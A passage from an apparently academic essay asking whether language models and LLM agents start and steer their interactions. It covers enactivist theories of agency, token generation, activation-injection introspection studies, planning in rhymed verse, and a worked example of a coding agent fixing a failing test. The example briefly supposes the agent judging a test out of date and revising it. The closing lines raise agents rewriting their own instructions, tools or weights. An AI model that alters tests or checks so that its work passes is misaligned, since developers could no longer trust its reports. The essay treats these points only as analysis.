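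The automaton's behaviour can nevertheless look like the pursuit of a goal. Barandiaran and Almendros explain this by calling the behaviour purpose-structured and purpose-bounded but not purposeful. It is purpose-structured because the training text is full of people planning, arguing and explaining things for reasons, and the output takes on the same shape. It is purpose-bounded because later training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. It is not purposeful because that would involve concern for the goal at every stage. The steps of a printed recipe similarly lead to a cake, although the recipe has no goal of its own.

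The idea of purpose-structured behaviour explains why a sensible-looking plan isn't proof of a purpose. But it also makes the claim that models lack purposes very hard to test by observing them, because any goal-directed behaviour could be purpose-structured instead. Only facts about how a system is organised could show whether it has purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably accept this, since the 2009 paper already treated the study of organisation as more reliable than the study of behaviour.

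The word "automaton" fits language models less well in one respect, because clockwork figures don't write instructions for themselves. A language model takes commands as text and produces text, so with suitable software it can command itself and other models, and it can partly evaluate whether the results match the stated goal. Barandiaran and Almendros describe these abilities but still call the model an automaton, because it has no norms or identity of its own. For the narrower question of what changes the interaction, a machine that issues its own next instruction is quite different from one that only follows a fixed program.

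Barandiaran and Almendros's account of writing with a language model also makes the model look less passive than their verdict suggests. When someone writes with pen and paper, the writer organises the text and the page only holds it. An autocomplete tool that has processed someone's earlier documents offers the next words before the writer has chosen any, and the writer may accept them as exactly what was meant. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency, halfway between intending something oneself and extending one's mind into a tool. They remark that in the classic examples of extended minds, such as a person using a notebook, most of the complexity was always on the person's side. With a language model, it may not be. A sentence may originate in the exchange between writer and model, and assigning it to either one would be arbitrary.

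They allow that very large digital systems could reveal new forms of agency, but think that anything like today's models may never meet some requirements, such as having a living body. They also suggest that the lack of agency may be a safety feature, since a system that could create its own norms could also revolt.

### Stakes, bodies and other people's goals

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of language. They argue that engineers treat a language as a finished thing that enough text can capture. Enactivists see it as something people do together, and some prefer the verb "languaging". On this view, human language involves embodiment, participation and precariousness, all of which models lack.

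Most of this bears on the other two conditions, individuality and normativity. The argument from precariousness concerns both. Precariousness is the constant risk that a process, such as a living body, a skilled movement or an awkward conversation, will fall apart unless something keeps it going. ChatGPT risks nothing when it generates text, and the only values in the exchange are those of its users and makers. Embodiment matters to Birhane and McGann because bodily needs give people reasons to talk and shared experience helps them when words fail. This may explain why human speech means something to the speaker, but it does not show which party starts or steers a conversation.

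Participation is more relevant to asymmetry. Birhane and McGann cite research finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds. Someone who asks "which one do you mean?" changes what the other person does next, and so helps to steer the exchange. Birhane and McGann contrast this with chatbots, which rarely asked for clarification. In their view, a model is no more a collaborator than a sculptor's clay is. They also compare it to a video game that keeps generating new landscape in whatever direction the player chooses to walk.

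The comparison with a game fits the chatbots of 2023 fairly well. The evidence about clarifying questions is weaker. Developers can get a model to ask more of them through training or a line in the prompt, so we can't learn much from this habit about what kind of system a model is.

Birhane and McGann's most interesting claim concerns "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people use to get past automatic filters on social media. Users write "unalive" for dead and "accountants" for sex workers because these conversations matter to them and the platforms suppress the plain words. A model could swap words in this way if prompted, but Birhane and McGann doubt that it would do so spontaneously to keep a conversation going. They argue that if models were under that kind of pressure, we would probably already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about instead of "passively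 generating text in response to prompts".

This claim about asymmetry is one of the few in this literature that observation could refute. It needs careful handling, though, because a model that kept returning to one subject would be changing the course of its conversations but might not want anything, just as a tremor has no aim. A model might also affect its interactions without ever changing the subject, for example by ending them.

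Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that an organism's basic goal is to go on existing, and that it has this goal because it continuously makes itself, not because anyone gave it the goal. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, always come from outside, through its programmers, its data and the environment in which it runs. Jaeger thinks large datasets and loosely supervised training only make this harder to see. A language model still has the task of completing text, however general that task is, and he predicts that no such model will ever set its own goals.

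As it stands, this argument is about normativity. Jaeger also mentions something close to interactional asymmetry. Following the philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, he says that an organism has to initiate actions that suit its surroundings, or refuse to act, and he calls this the interactive dimension of agency. But he offers little separate evidence that algorithms lack it. He infers that they act on someone else's behalf or not at all because their goals come from someone else. The 2009 conditions treat the source of a system's goals and the source of its actions as separate questions. A sheepdog brings in the flock because the shepherd wants it in, but the dog is still the source of its own running. The example shows that something can be the source of its movements even when someone else supplies the goal they serve. It doesn't show that an algorithm could be an agent, because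 dogs also have norms of their own.

The same problem affects the terms used in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025). The paper calls a system "agentic" if it gives an impression of autonomy, as LLM agents do, and "agential" if it is fully autonomous and produces and maintains itself, which so far only organisms do. This matches the distinction between automatic and autonomous systems quite closely. But because an agential system must produce itself, LLM agents are excluded regardless of what drives their interactions.

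### Passive learning and active use

Another argument for calling models passive comes from active inference, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and act to bring the input and the predictions together. The theory is related to the free energy principle and shares some concerns with enactivism, but is not a branch of it. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) accept that brains and generative AI both rely on models that can generate predictions. They stress that an organism's model also has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its actions, whereas generative AI systems learn passive models without this control. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table, for example, learns what pushing does. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that intervening in the world constantly tests an organism's models, and that this is essential to genuine understanding.

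Rafiee and Sutton make a similar point using the example of traffic lights. A system that learns from recordings may predict perfectly that yellow follows green and red follows yellow. But knowing the sequence doesn't help if the light breaks or someone needs to stop the traffic. A system that had learned by acting could intervene and explore when the pattern failed.

These are serious points about learning, but they don't settle who steers an interaction after learning ends. Someone who learned chess entirely from books still chooses every move in her first game. Similarly, a passively trained model could in principle be active in use, if its output determined what it received next.

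Training has also become less passive. Barandiaran and Almendros describe methods in which a model generates several chains of reasoning and receives rewards based on their quality, so that it learns partly from its own attempts. Rafiee and Sutton, who favour this kind of training, see a structural resemblance between it and enactive ideas, because a learner that acts can gather its own data, but they add that important elements are still missing. "Passive" therefore describes the first stage of training, on existing text, much better than it describes what follows.

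Active inference can also support the view that language models are agents. *Predictive Minds* (2023) quotes Pezzulo and colleagues on the contrast between language models and living things, but goes on to treat the models as unusual active inference agents, because the theory should apply to many kinds of computational structure and not just to neurons. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that an artificial agent could have an intrinsic norm of minimising expected free energy, the quantity by which active inference ranks possible courses of action. It also raises the objection that a program might model autonomy without having any. Both the proposal and the objection concern where norms come from, but a system could lack an intrinsic norm and still be the source of changes in its interactions.

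### Looser accounts of agency

In 2023, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argued that language models have separated agency from intelligence, because they can act successfully without understanding anything. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse this and call language models "(collective) intelligence without agency", since the intelligence in the output comes from the many people whose writing the models were trained on.

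The disagreement depends on what counts as an agent. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier goes back to Floridi and Jeff Sanders's 2004 definition, in which an agent is a system that initiates a transformation in its environment, produces an effect on it or exerts power over it. A "patient", by contrast, is acted on or responds, at least initially. Floridi and Sanders accept that an earthquake is as much an agent as a person is. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause" or "force", and prefers to keep the word for things that have some control over what they do.

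Floridi and Sanders's definition includes its own asymmetry, which makes it hard to apply to chatbots. A chatbot produces effects, so it is an agent under one clause. But it also begins by responding to a user, which is how the definition describes a patient. Read strictly, the definition supports calling the user the agent at the start of each exchange.

Van Lier's own proposal is close to that. A model produces no text without a prompt, and rarely produces good text unless a user checks and corrects it, so the two produce the text together. Borrowing a concept from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, van Lier treats them as one collaborative agent in which the human supervises and the model is a dependent part. This fits someone drafting a letter with ChatGPT very well, but it fits a scaffold that runs overnight less well because no one supervises the individual steps. Van Lier limits the claim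 to current models. Van Lier also asks whether a model could settle anything without a prompt, and whether it could choose not to respond. The second question matters because the 2009 definition accepts halting an interaction as a minimal form of modulation.

The later paper *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets out a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's actions must always depend on its accessible history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and must in turn change all three. The agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. It doesn't matter whether the original goals came from a designer, as a machine's do, or, loosely speaking, from evolution, as an animal's do. This directly challenges Jaeger's argument, although Jaeger could answer that an organism's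 goal of staying alive is part of what it is and not a task that evolution assigned to it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that current models fall short of agency, partly because they still need an initial prompt and people still prescribe what they should learn. They think two existing systems have parts that could be combined into something that qualifies. The first is a 2023 simulation by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which language models controlled the inhabitants of a virtual town. Each character began with a paragraph of description, kept a record of what happened to it and planned each day. One character, Isabella Rodriguez, was prompted to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans. The second is Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that designed and ran chemistry experiments with laboratory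 equipment, but had a fixed set of tools and started afresh after each experiment.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say one could argue that the simulated townspeople are genuine agents within their own world, though Park and colleagues didn't claim this. The party is a mixed example of asymmetry. People supplied Isabella's goal, and the guests changed their plans because of an invitation. But each character's response also depended on its stored record, and some characters declined. How much of this to credit to the character depends on whether that record, which belongs to the scaffold, counts as part of the character.

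This threshold also classifies simple organisms differently from the 2009 conditions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say that a single-celled organism regulates itself but isn't an agent, because its responses depend on what kind of organism it is and not on its individual experience. Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium as their standard example of an agent. A future LLM agent with a long memory might therefore meet the 2024 threshold but fail the 2009 conditions. This wouldn't refute either account, because they identify different properties.

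In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues avoid some of this dispute by defining a weaker property, functional agency. A system has it if it can generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat lacks it because it cannot adapt. A language model has a modest degree of it, since it adjusts to the conversation but relies on correlations between prompts and responses. People have more. Miehling and colleagues call a model "stateful" because the conversation so far shapes each reply, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros say it has no internal state. Both descriptions can be true if the state is text that the surrounding software supplies again for each reply.

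Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy over means, and they cite Barandiaran and Almendros for the stronger idea of autonomy over ends. This distinction helps explain the partial verdict on asymmetry. An LLM agent told to grow a business might open a new channel to customers or shut an old one, and either step would change what could reach it afterwards. Its goal would still have come from somebody else, which counts against normativity but not against asymmetry. But autonomy over means doesn't guarantee asymmetry. A self-driving car that brakes earlier on ice has adapted its means without changing how the road, sensors and controls connect it to its surroundings.

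## What a language model does with a single prompt

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model reactive, partly on the grounds that it has no internal state. A system is reactive in this sense if its output depends only on its present input, an internal structure that doesn't change, and chance. One can check this description by following a single reply from first token to last.

### One reply, token by token

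Barandiaran and Almendros work through the prompt "Elephants don't play" with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Later models are larger but keep the same basic design. Software splits the phrase into five tokens ("Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play"). It then replaces each token with a list of 12,288 numbers that places it relative to the others in the model's 50,257-token vocabulary. Words with related meanings get similar lists.

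The lists then pass through 96 blocks of calculation. In each block, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "play" comes to reflect that the sentence is about elephants. A small network then transforms the lists using what training has stored in the weights. After the last block, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. "Chess" gets a high probability, perhaps because the training text mentions a well-known robotics paper called "Elephants Don't Play Chess".

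Chance enters only at this step, when the software randomly draws one token according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature determines how often less likely tokens come up, and at zero the software always takes the most probable one. If the software draws "chess", the sentence is nearly over, whereas "video" makes "games" very likely to come next. A single draw can therefore change everything that follows, but the model's weights determine how it affects the probabilities of later tokens.

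In every block, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for each token. When it processes later tokens, it uses the key to find the earlier token and the value as the information to take from it. The software stores both in the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to repeat much of its earlier work for each new token. These entries stay the same for the rest of the reply because they depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it. The cycle continues until the software draws an end token or reaches a length limit.

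If a five-token prompt leads to a 500-token reply, 499 of the 504 tokens behind the last one came from the model. A short equation nevertheless supports calling the whole process reactive. For a prompt x and a reply made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right is a probability that the model computes as it generates the reply. With the weights and settings held constant, the prompt determines the probability of every possible reply before the first token appears. Autoregression adds only the random selection of one reply according to these probabilities.

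This is true, but it doesn't separate language models from agents. If we knew the complete physical state of the diver on the cliff, we could in principle also work out the probability of everything she might do in the next two seconds, as long as nothing disturbed her. The 2009 condition requires changes in the coupling to depend on the agent's state, and a predictable agent can meet that requirement.

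### The 2009 equations applied to a reply

The 2009 equations involve a system (S), its environment (E), the conditions on their exchange (Q) and the conditions the system can change (p). The equations describe continuous change, but they are easy to adapt to a language model's reply, which is generated one token at a time.

S most naturally consists of the cache and the activations, the numbers the model computes in its blocks. The weights don't change during the reply, so they belong in Q, which includes constraints inside the system. Q also includes the temperature, the length limit and the rule about who adds the next token. The user belongs in E.

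It is harder to say whether the text written so far belongs to the system S or the environment E. If it belongs to E, the model and the text are coupled, since the activations depend on the text and each token added to the text depends on the activations. But this environment is unusual, because only the model changes it during the reply. If the text belongs to S, the environment does nothing during the reply, and the equations describe a system running by itself from a starting state that the user supplied.

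On either reading, most of what happens in a reply changes S or E but not p. Suppose a reply begins with "I'll answer in French." This affects every later token, so one could say that the model has changed the conditions under which it writes. But the same weights process the French text under the same rules, so one could equally say that a variable has taken a new value. Conditions and variables were already hard to separate in the 2009 paper, and they are harder to separate in a language model because its instructions and its output are both text.

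The clearest candidate for p is whose turn it is. The next token comes from the model until an end token, and from the user after that. Whose turn it is determines which influences can operate at all, so it is more like the diver's contact with the ground than like her speed.

### What "no internal state" leaves out

Barandiaran and Almendros suggest asking a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret. The model has nowhere to store the number, so if the user later asks for it, the model computes an answer from a conversation that doesn't contain the number. Some newer models can write it in working notes that the user doesn't see, but those notes are also text.

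Each random draw in a language model's reply selects a token, and the tokens and the weights determine everything else. If the software deleted the model's cache, it could rebuild the cache from the text. A model therefore can't pick a number at random and hold it only in its activations.

But the model still has a state, even though software can rebuild it. For each token, GPT-3 passes more than a million numbers from block to block (96 lists of 12,288), while the token itself is one of only 50,257 possibilities. The text doesn't contain those numbers, just as the symbol √2 doesn't contain the digits of the square root of two. Researchers can test whether the numbers have effects of their own by changing them without changing the text.

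Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this in *Latent Introspection* (2026) with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They wrote both sides of a short exchange in advance. While the model processed it, they added a pattern of numbers associated with a concept, such as love or programming, to the activations in the model's middle layers. They then stopped adding the pattern, kept the cache and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words of the conversation were the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the cache.

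With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the figures were 39.9% and 0.8%. Injection hardly affected answers to factual questions with obvious answers, but it shifted answers to questions about common misconceptions by up to 25.8 percentage points, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. General uncertainty wouldn't explain why the model's later layers also carried information about which of nine concepts was present. In the best condition, this information reached 1.66 bits out of a possible 3.17, although the model never identified cats or bread.

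In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic tested whether models use their earlier activations to judge whether they meant to say something. Lindsey showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word it brought to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared.

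Another of Lindsey's tests resembles the secret-number example. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than when they were told not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1 the match had faded by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on the written sentence. A model can therefore have a representation that doesn't show in its output, though in this test the user's instruction produced it.

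These abilities are unreliable. When Lindsey asked models directly about injected concepts, Opus 4.1 detected and named them in only about 20% of trials, even with the best settings, although it gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also warns that injection is unlike anything that happens in normal use and that the mechanisms may be shallow. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same kind of detection in openly available models and traced how it works in one, Gemma-3 27B. Some features, meaning patterns of activity linked to a recognisable concept or function, respond to the injection and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Before the training that turned it into a chatbot, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Training therefore built the ability to detect injections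 into the weights, and the conversation only uses it.

A model has an internal state during a conversation, and its later output depends on that state. In normal use, the text and the weights completely determine the state. That doesn't rule it out as S in the 2009 equations, since a diver's state is also the product of her past. The larger difference is that the model's state lasts for only one conversation, and every new conversation starts from the same point.

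### Planning ahead in rhymed verse

An internal state bears more on who steers a reply if it shapes many tokens ahead. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a model's path to the next output as "instantaneously reactive", and they report that it is very hard for models to take future tokens into account. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether they do. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two possibilities. A model might improvise each word and look for a rhyme at the end, or it might choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

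In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well. In 25 other poems, they injected features for a word they chose, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

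Three studies from 2026 looked for the same thing in open models, with mixed results. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reported the most positive results in *What's the plan?*, which tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered the activations at a single token near the end of the first line to push the model towards a different rhyme. One model originally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

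Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the line set up the rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word, then having each model fill in the final word again. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. In a similar test with questions, pushing a model towards an answer beginning with a consonant changed "an" to "a". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

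Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more cautious. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and counted something as a plan only if it both caused the planned word and shaped the words before it. The largest model met this standard on short tasks. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote "an", and removing them made "an" less likely. In couplets, the researchers could switch the larger models' final rhyme about 40% of the time, but the earlier words didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme. Instead, the model seemed to use the first line when it was near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place during their test, which may have hidden a weak effect that the test by Maar and colleagues could detect.

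*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model can contain information at one point in a text without relying on it there. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models that Ma and Rui tested, a simple statistical tool could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3 27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. In the other models almost none did, because those models still relied on the rhyming word itself.

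Some models form a plan and write towards it, at least over about eight words. The negative results are weak evidence about today's leading systems, because they come from fairly small models and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family. A model with a plan is not "instantaneously reactive", because a state from several tokens earlier is steering the sentence. But the plan still comes from the first line and the weights, and it doesn't change how the model and the user are connected.

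### Starting from an empty prompt

Software can also run a model with no user text. The model needs something to process, so the software typically supplies a marker for the beginning of a document. The model computes probabilities for the first token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats for each later token. A model that has only been through its first stage of training might produce the opening of a news story on one run and computer code on the next.

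This partly answers van Lier's question about whether a model could settle anything without a prompt. The user hasn't supplied a topic, so the topic must come from the model's weights and random sampling. The claim that the prompt drives everything a model does is therefore too strong.

This doesn't show that the model has taken the initiative, because someone still has to start the run. Runs differ because of random sampling, and at a temperature of zero the model would in principle write the same text each time. There is also no interaction to modulate, since no one else is taking part. A prompt such as "Write whatever you like" brings a user back in, but mostly it separates the occasion for the text, which the user still provides, from the subject, which the model now provides.

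### End tokens and ended conversations

Barandiaran and colleagues accept "halting a coupling" as the minimal form of modulation, and every language model that can produce an end token seems at first able to do this.

The end token is an ordinary entry in the vocabulary. The model gives it a probability at each step, and the reply ends if the software draws it. Hanna and Ameisen's work on couplets shows how a similar kind of stopping can depend on internal state. Partway through the second line, features that signal an approaching line ending become active. Once the rhyme is in place, other features cause the model to end the line. A reply also stops when it reaches the length limit, regardless of the model's state. Even if the last few words are identical, the two endings differ in the same way as the dive and the fall, because only the ending produced by the end token depends on S.

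It is less clear what the end token halts. It stops the model from writing, but the user wasn't affecting the model during the reply. Once the reply is over, the user can write again, so the end token opens the conversation to outside influence. It changes p, because it changes who supplies the next token, and the model makes this change regularly. That is enough to satisfy the third equation, read literally. But a ticket machine that returns to its start screen after each sale does much the same, and simple devices can satisfy the equation, as the thermostat example showed.

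Since 2025, some Claude models have also been able to end a conversation so that the user can't add to it. This fits the phrase "halting a coupling" much better than a refusal does, because after a refusal the user can still rephrase the request and try again. If the model's output determines when the conversation ends, then the model has changed a condition of the interaction that matters to both sides.

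One objection is that Anthropic created the option and could take it away. The 2009 definition doesn't seem to exclude such an option, since it has no requirement about who put a condition within the system's reach. Anthropic's training also shaped when the model uses the option, but that concerns normativity rather than interactional asymmetry.

A better objection is that the user has more control over the connection than the model does. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent constrains its coupling with the environment in a way that the environment typically does not. But a chatbot's environment includes a person who can stop a reply halfway, walk away or open a new conversation a moment later. This objection can't be decisive, because either of two people on the telephone can hang up and both are agents. It does mean that being able to end a conversation gives a model only a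 fairly small share of control over the interaction. If we stipulate that the model is the system, a model with that ability probably meets the minimal standard for that one coupling, whereas a model that only produces ordinary end tokens meets it just in the sense that a ticket machine does.

### Activity between prompts

Organisms also respond to stimuli, as the diver did when somebody shouted, so being reactive might not distinguish a model from an organism. The usual reply is that an organism stays active between stimuli. Barandiaran and colleagues describe living things as systems that "must continuously interact with their environment" to maintain themselves, and experimenters have measured spontaneous behaviour in animals whose surroundings don't change. In the notation of the 2009 paper, an organism's S keeps changing even if E stays the same, while a model's S changes only during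 a call.

This is a real difference, but the asymmetry condition doesn't directly require constant activity. Some bacteria survive for years as spores with almost no detectable metabolism, and we don't conclude from this that they weren't agents while they were swimming. A model partway through a long reply is also active without any new stimulus, even if only for a minute.

An organism's activity matters less than how that activity changes its next response. A bacterium that has used up its reserves may respond differently to the same trace of sugar than it did an hour earlier, because it has changed in a way the sugar didn't cause. But if a user sends a language model the same prompt an hour later with the same settings, each possible reply has the same probability as before.

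## What changes when a model runs in a tool-calling loop

When an LLM runs as an agent, each call may change a file, send an email or start a program, and the scaffold includes the result in the next prompt. The model computes each token just as it would in a chat, but its earlier output now affects its later input through things outside the text.

### Repairing a failing test

Suppose an online shop gives a 10% discount on orders of €100 or more. An automatic test checks that the shop's software charges €90 for an order of exactly €100. The test fails, and a developer types "Fix the failing test" to a coding agent.

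This message is the trigger. The scaffold combines it with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any stored notes, and sends everything to the model as a prompt. The model outputs a request to run the tests. Some scaffolds have what Reid and colleagues call approval checkpoints, where a person has to allow an action before it happens. Without a checkpoint, the scaffold runs the tests at once and adds the result ("expected 90, got 100") to the next prompt.

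The second call produces a request to open the file that calculates prices. The code there gives the discount only on orders above €100. The third call corrects this rule, and the fourth runs the tests again. The original test now passes, but another fails because its author had relied on the old rule, so the loop continues. Eventually the model produces a message with no tool request, reporting that all the tests pass. The scaffold treats this as the end of the run, shows the developer the message and waits.

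Commercial coding agents work in much the same way. Bolin (2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A summary of that post by second-brain-nuxt, also titled *Unrolling the Codex Agent Loop*, distinguishes an inner loop from an outer one. In the inner loop, model calls and tool results alternate until the model gives a final response. The system then waits for the user's next message in the outer loop, which is the only loop a plain chatbot has.

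The inner loop gives the model an environment with its own behaviour. During a single reply, only the model changes the text. In the repair, software that the model didn't write produces the test results, which may be unexpected. The model's edits change how that software behaves, and its behaviour changes what the model computes next, so both coupling equations of the 2009 paper describe real effects. The model's output also helps select its next input. For example, the pricing file appears in the prompt because the model requested it in an earlier output.

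Reid and colleagues don't count every automatic process that uses a language model as an agent. A programmer could write a script that runs the tests, sends the error to a model, applies the suggested correction and runs the tests again. With luck, the script would repair the same bug by the same steps as the agent. But the programmer would have set the order of those steps in advance, so if the fault had been in a different file, the script would still have followed them, whereas the agent could have looked elsewhere.

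### Five questions about one run

Whether a system starts and steers its interactions can be divided into five questions. Who starts the run? Who picks the next exchange, such as opening one file rather than another? Who changes the terms of the interaction, meaning what can pass between the system and its surroundings, and when? Who keeps the run going? Who ends it? The answer to each may be a person, a program or part of a program.

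The 2009 condition is mainly about who changes the terms of the interaction, which is what modulation means. Ending the run can also count, as the minimal case, but starting it isn't required. Choosing the next exchange usually isn't modulation. Opening the pricing file, for example, brings in new information through a channel that was already open.

The answers for the coding agent depend on where we draw the system's boundary. In this table, the operator is the developer, who also set up the agent and its permissions.

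| Question | Model alone | Model plus scaffold | Model plus scaffold plus operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the run? | The environment: the scaffold calls the model | The environment: the developer sends a message | The system: the developer is part of it |
| Who picks the next exchange? | The system, though the scaffold may refuse a request | The system, unless the developer has to approve the step | The system |
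| Who changes the terms? | Both: the model's output requests a change and the scaffold makes it | The system, within permissions that the developer sets | The system, which also sets the permissions |
| Who keeps the run going? | Both: the scaffold makes each call, but only if the last output requested a tool | The system, as long as the developer leaves it running | The system |
| Who ends it? | Usually the system, by giving a reply with no tool request | Usually the system, though the developer can interrupt | The system |

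If the operator counts as part of the system, then the system is always the source of the interaction, but this tells us little about the machine. We could likewise call a gardener with a spade the source of the digging without crediting the spade.

The model may contribute more than it seems to, even though it only produces tokens and the scaffold does everything else. Someone who runs a building site by telephone also produces only words, yet most of what happens on the site depends on them. The model's more important limitation is that it can only respond when the scaffold calls it, whereas the person on the telephone can also start a call.

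The model plus the scaffold is the most informative boundary, because it includes everything that runs after the developer's message and excludes the developer. But the system doesn't make this boundary itself. Engineers pair the model with a scaffold, and they could replace that scaffold with another. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it chooses an appropriate scaffold for each model after trying the model on a small set of tasks. The middle column therefore shows what the combination does if we stipulate that it is the system, but doesn't show that the combination is an individual.

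### What starts a run

The same repair could have begun without a message from the developer. The site that hosts the code could have started the agent when a colleague's change made a test fail. A timer set for nine every morning could have started it. Or the agent could have been working on something else, found that the tests would take 20 minutes, and scheduled itself to run again later.

A user's message starts a run and gives the agent its task. An outside event starts a run and provides some of the content, such as a report of which test failed, but somebody decided beforehand what the agent should do with such reports. A timer only starts the run, so the instructions must already be in place. Anthropic advises users who set up a scheduled task in Claude Code that "the task runs autonomously, so the prompt must be self-contained". A run with nobody present may therefore need more detailed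 instructions than a chat does, so a person's absence at the start isn't evidence that they contributed less to the run.

A wake-up that the model schedules is different because its timing depends on what has happened in the run. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes the choice in its agent program, Hermes, as one between "you set the clock" and "Hermes sets the clock". The second phrase could mean that the model's output sets the delay after each round, as in Claude Code, or that a programmer's rule sets it, for example by doubling the delay whenever nothing has changed. An observer might not see a difference, but the delay depends on the model's state only in the first case.

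If the system is the model plus the scaffold, a self-scheduled wake-up fits the modulation equation fairly well. The condition p is the time of the next contact with the code, and the change in p depends on the state of the system. The system can only choose a delay between a minute and an hour, but the diver also acts within a limit it can't change, which is gravity. Claude Code may also use a monitoring tool that watches for a change instead of repeating the prompt at intervals. The model's output then affects both when the next call starts and which outside events can start it.

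The case is weaker if the system is the model alone, because the scaffold stores the wake-up and the model computes nothing for this task until it arrives. Still, we would say that a woman who sets an alarm chose when to get up, even though she does nothing about it while she sleeps.

The user keeps a good deal of control in either case. Anthropic lists the pending wake-up among the user's scheduled tasks, where the user can cancel it. The blogger rickhigh, in *Claude Code*, adds that pressing Escape during the wait also cancels it. Another setting disables all scheduled tasks.

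### Acting later on a stored intention

The timing of an action can also depend on the agent's memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO-MEMORY, a system for keeping track of things an agent should do later. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to share some slides after they are approved. The system stores this as an intention with a goal, an optional condition for acting on it, a note of whether it applies once or repeatedly, and references to the supporting messages. A later discussion of revisions may bring the intention up again, but the agent should wait because the slides aren't approved yet. When the approval notice arrives, the agent shares the slides without a new request and removes the intention from its list. If it lacks a particular fact, it can ask for it before acting.

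The approval notice would have no such effect on an agent that hadn't stored the intention. Two copies of the same model, with the same weights and scaffold, can therefore respond differently to the same event if their histories differ. This is the main thing a single conversation with a model lacks. It weakens the claim that such agents are merely reactive, at least if the stored memory counts as part of the system.

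But the system also limits where intentions can come from. For each new one, the agent must cite something that has just arrived from outside, and an action being available doesn't count as evidence that the user wants it. The agent's history affects when it acts and exactly what it does, but the goal comes from the user's instructions or apparent needs.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, find a similar limit in proactive systems generally. They distinguish systems that predict what a user will want next, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and systems that manage whose turn it is to take the initiative. The second kind "decides what to do and continues doing it". But they say all three kinds choose actions within a task that somebody has already defined, and none can recognise when the definition leaves out something important.

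The coding example suggests that this limit isn't absolute. When the second test failed, the agent could have concluded that the program was right and the test was out of date, which would have slightly revised the task. But it would still have been serving the developer's request, so the example shows at most that the agent had some freedom in how to fulfil it.

### Rewriting the terms of interaction

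An agent can also change things that shape its later runs, such as its notes, instructions, tools, schedule and, in a few experimental systems, its weights. Whether this is modulation in the 2009 sense depends on how the change affects the agent's coupling with its environment.

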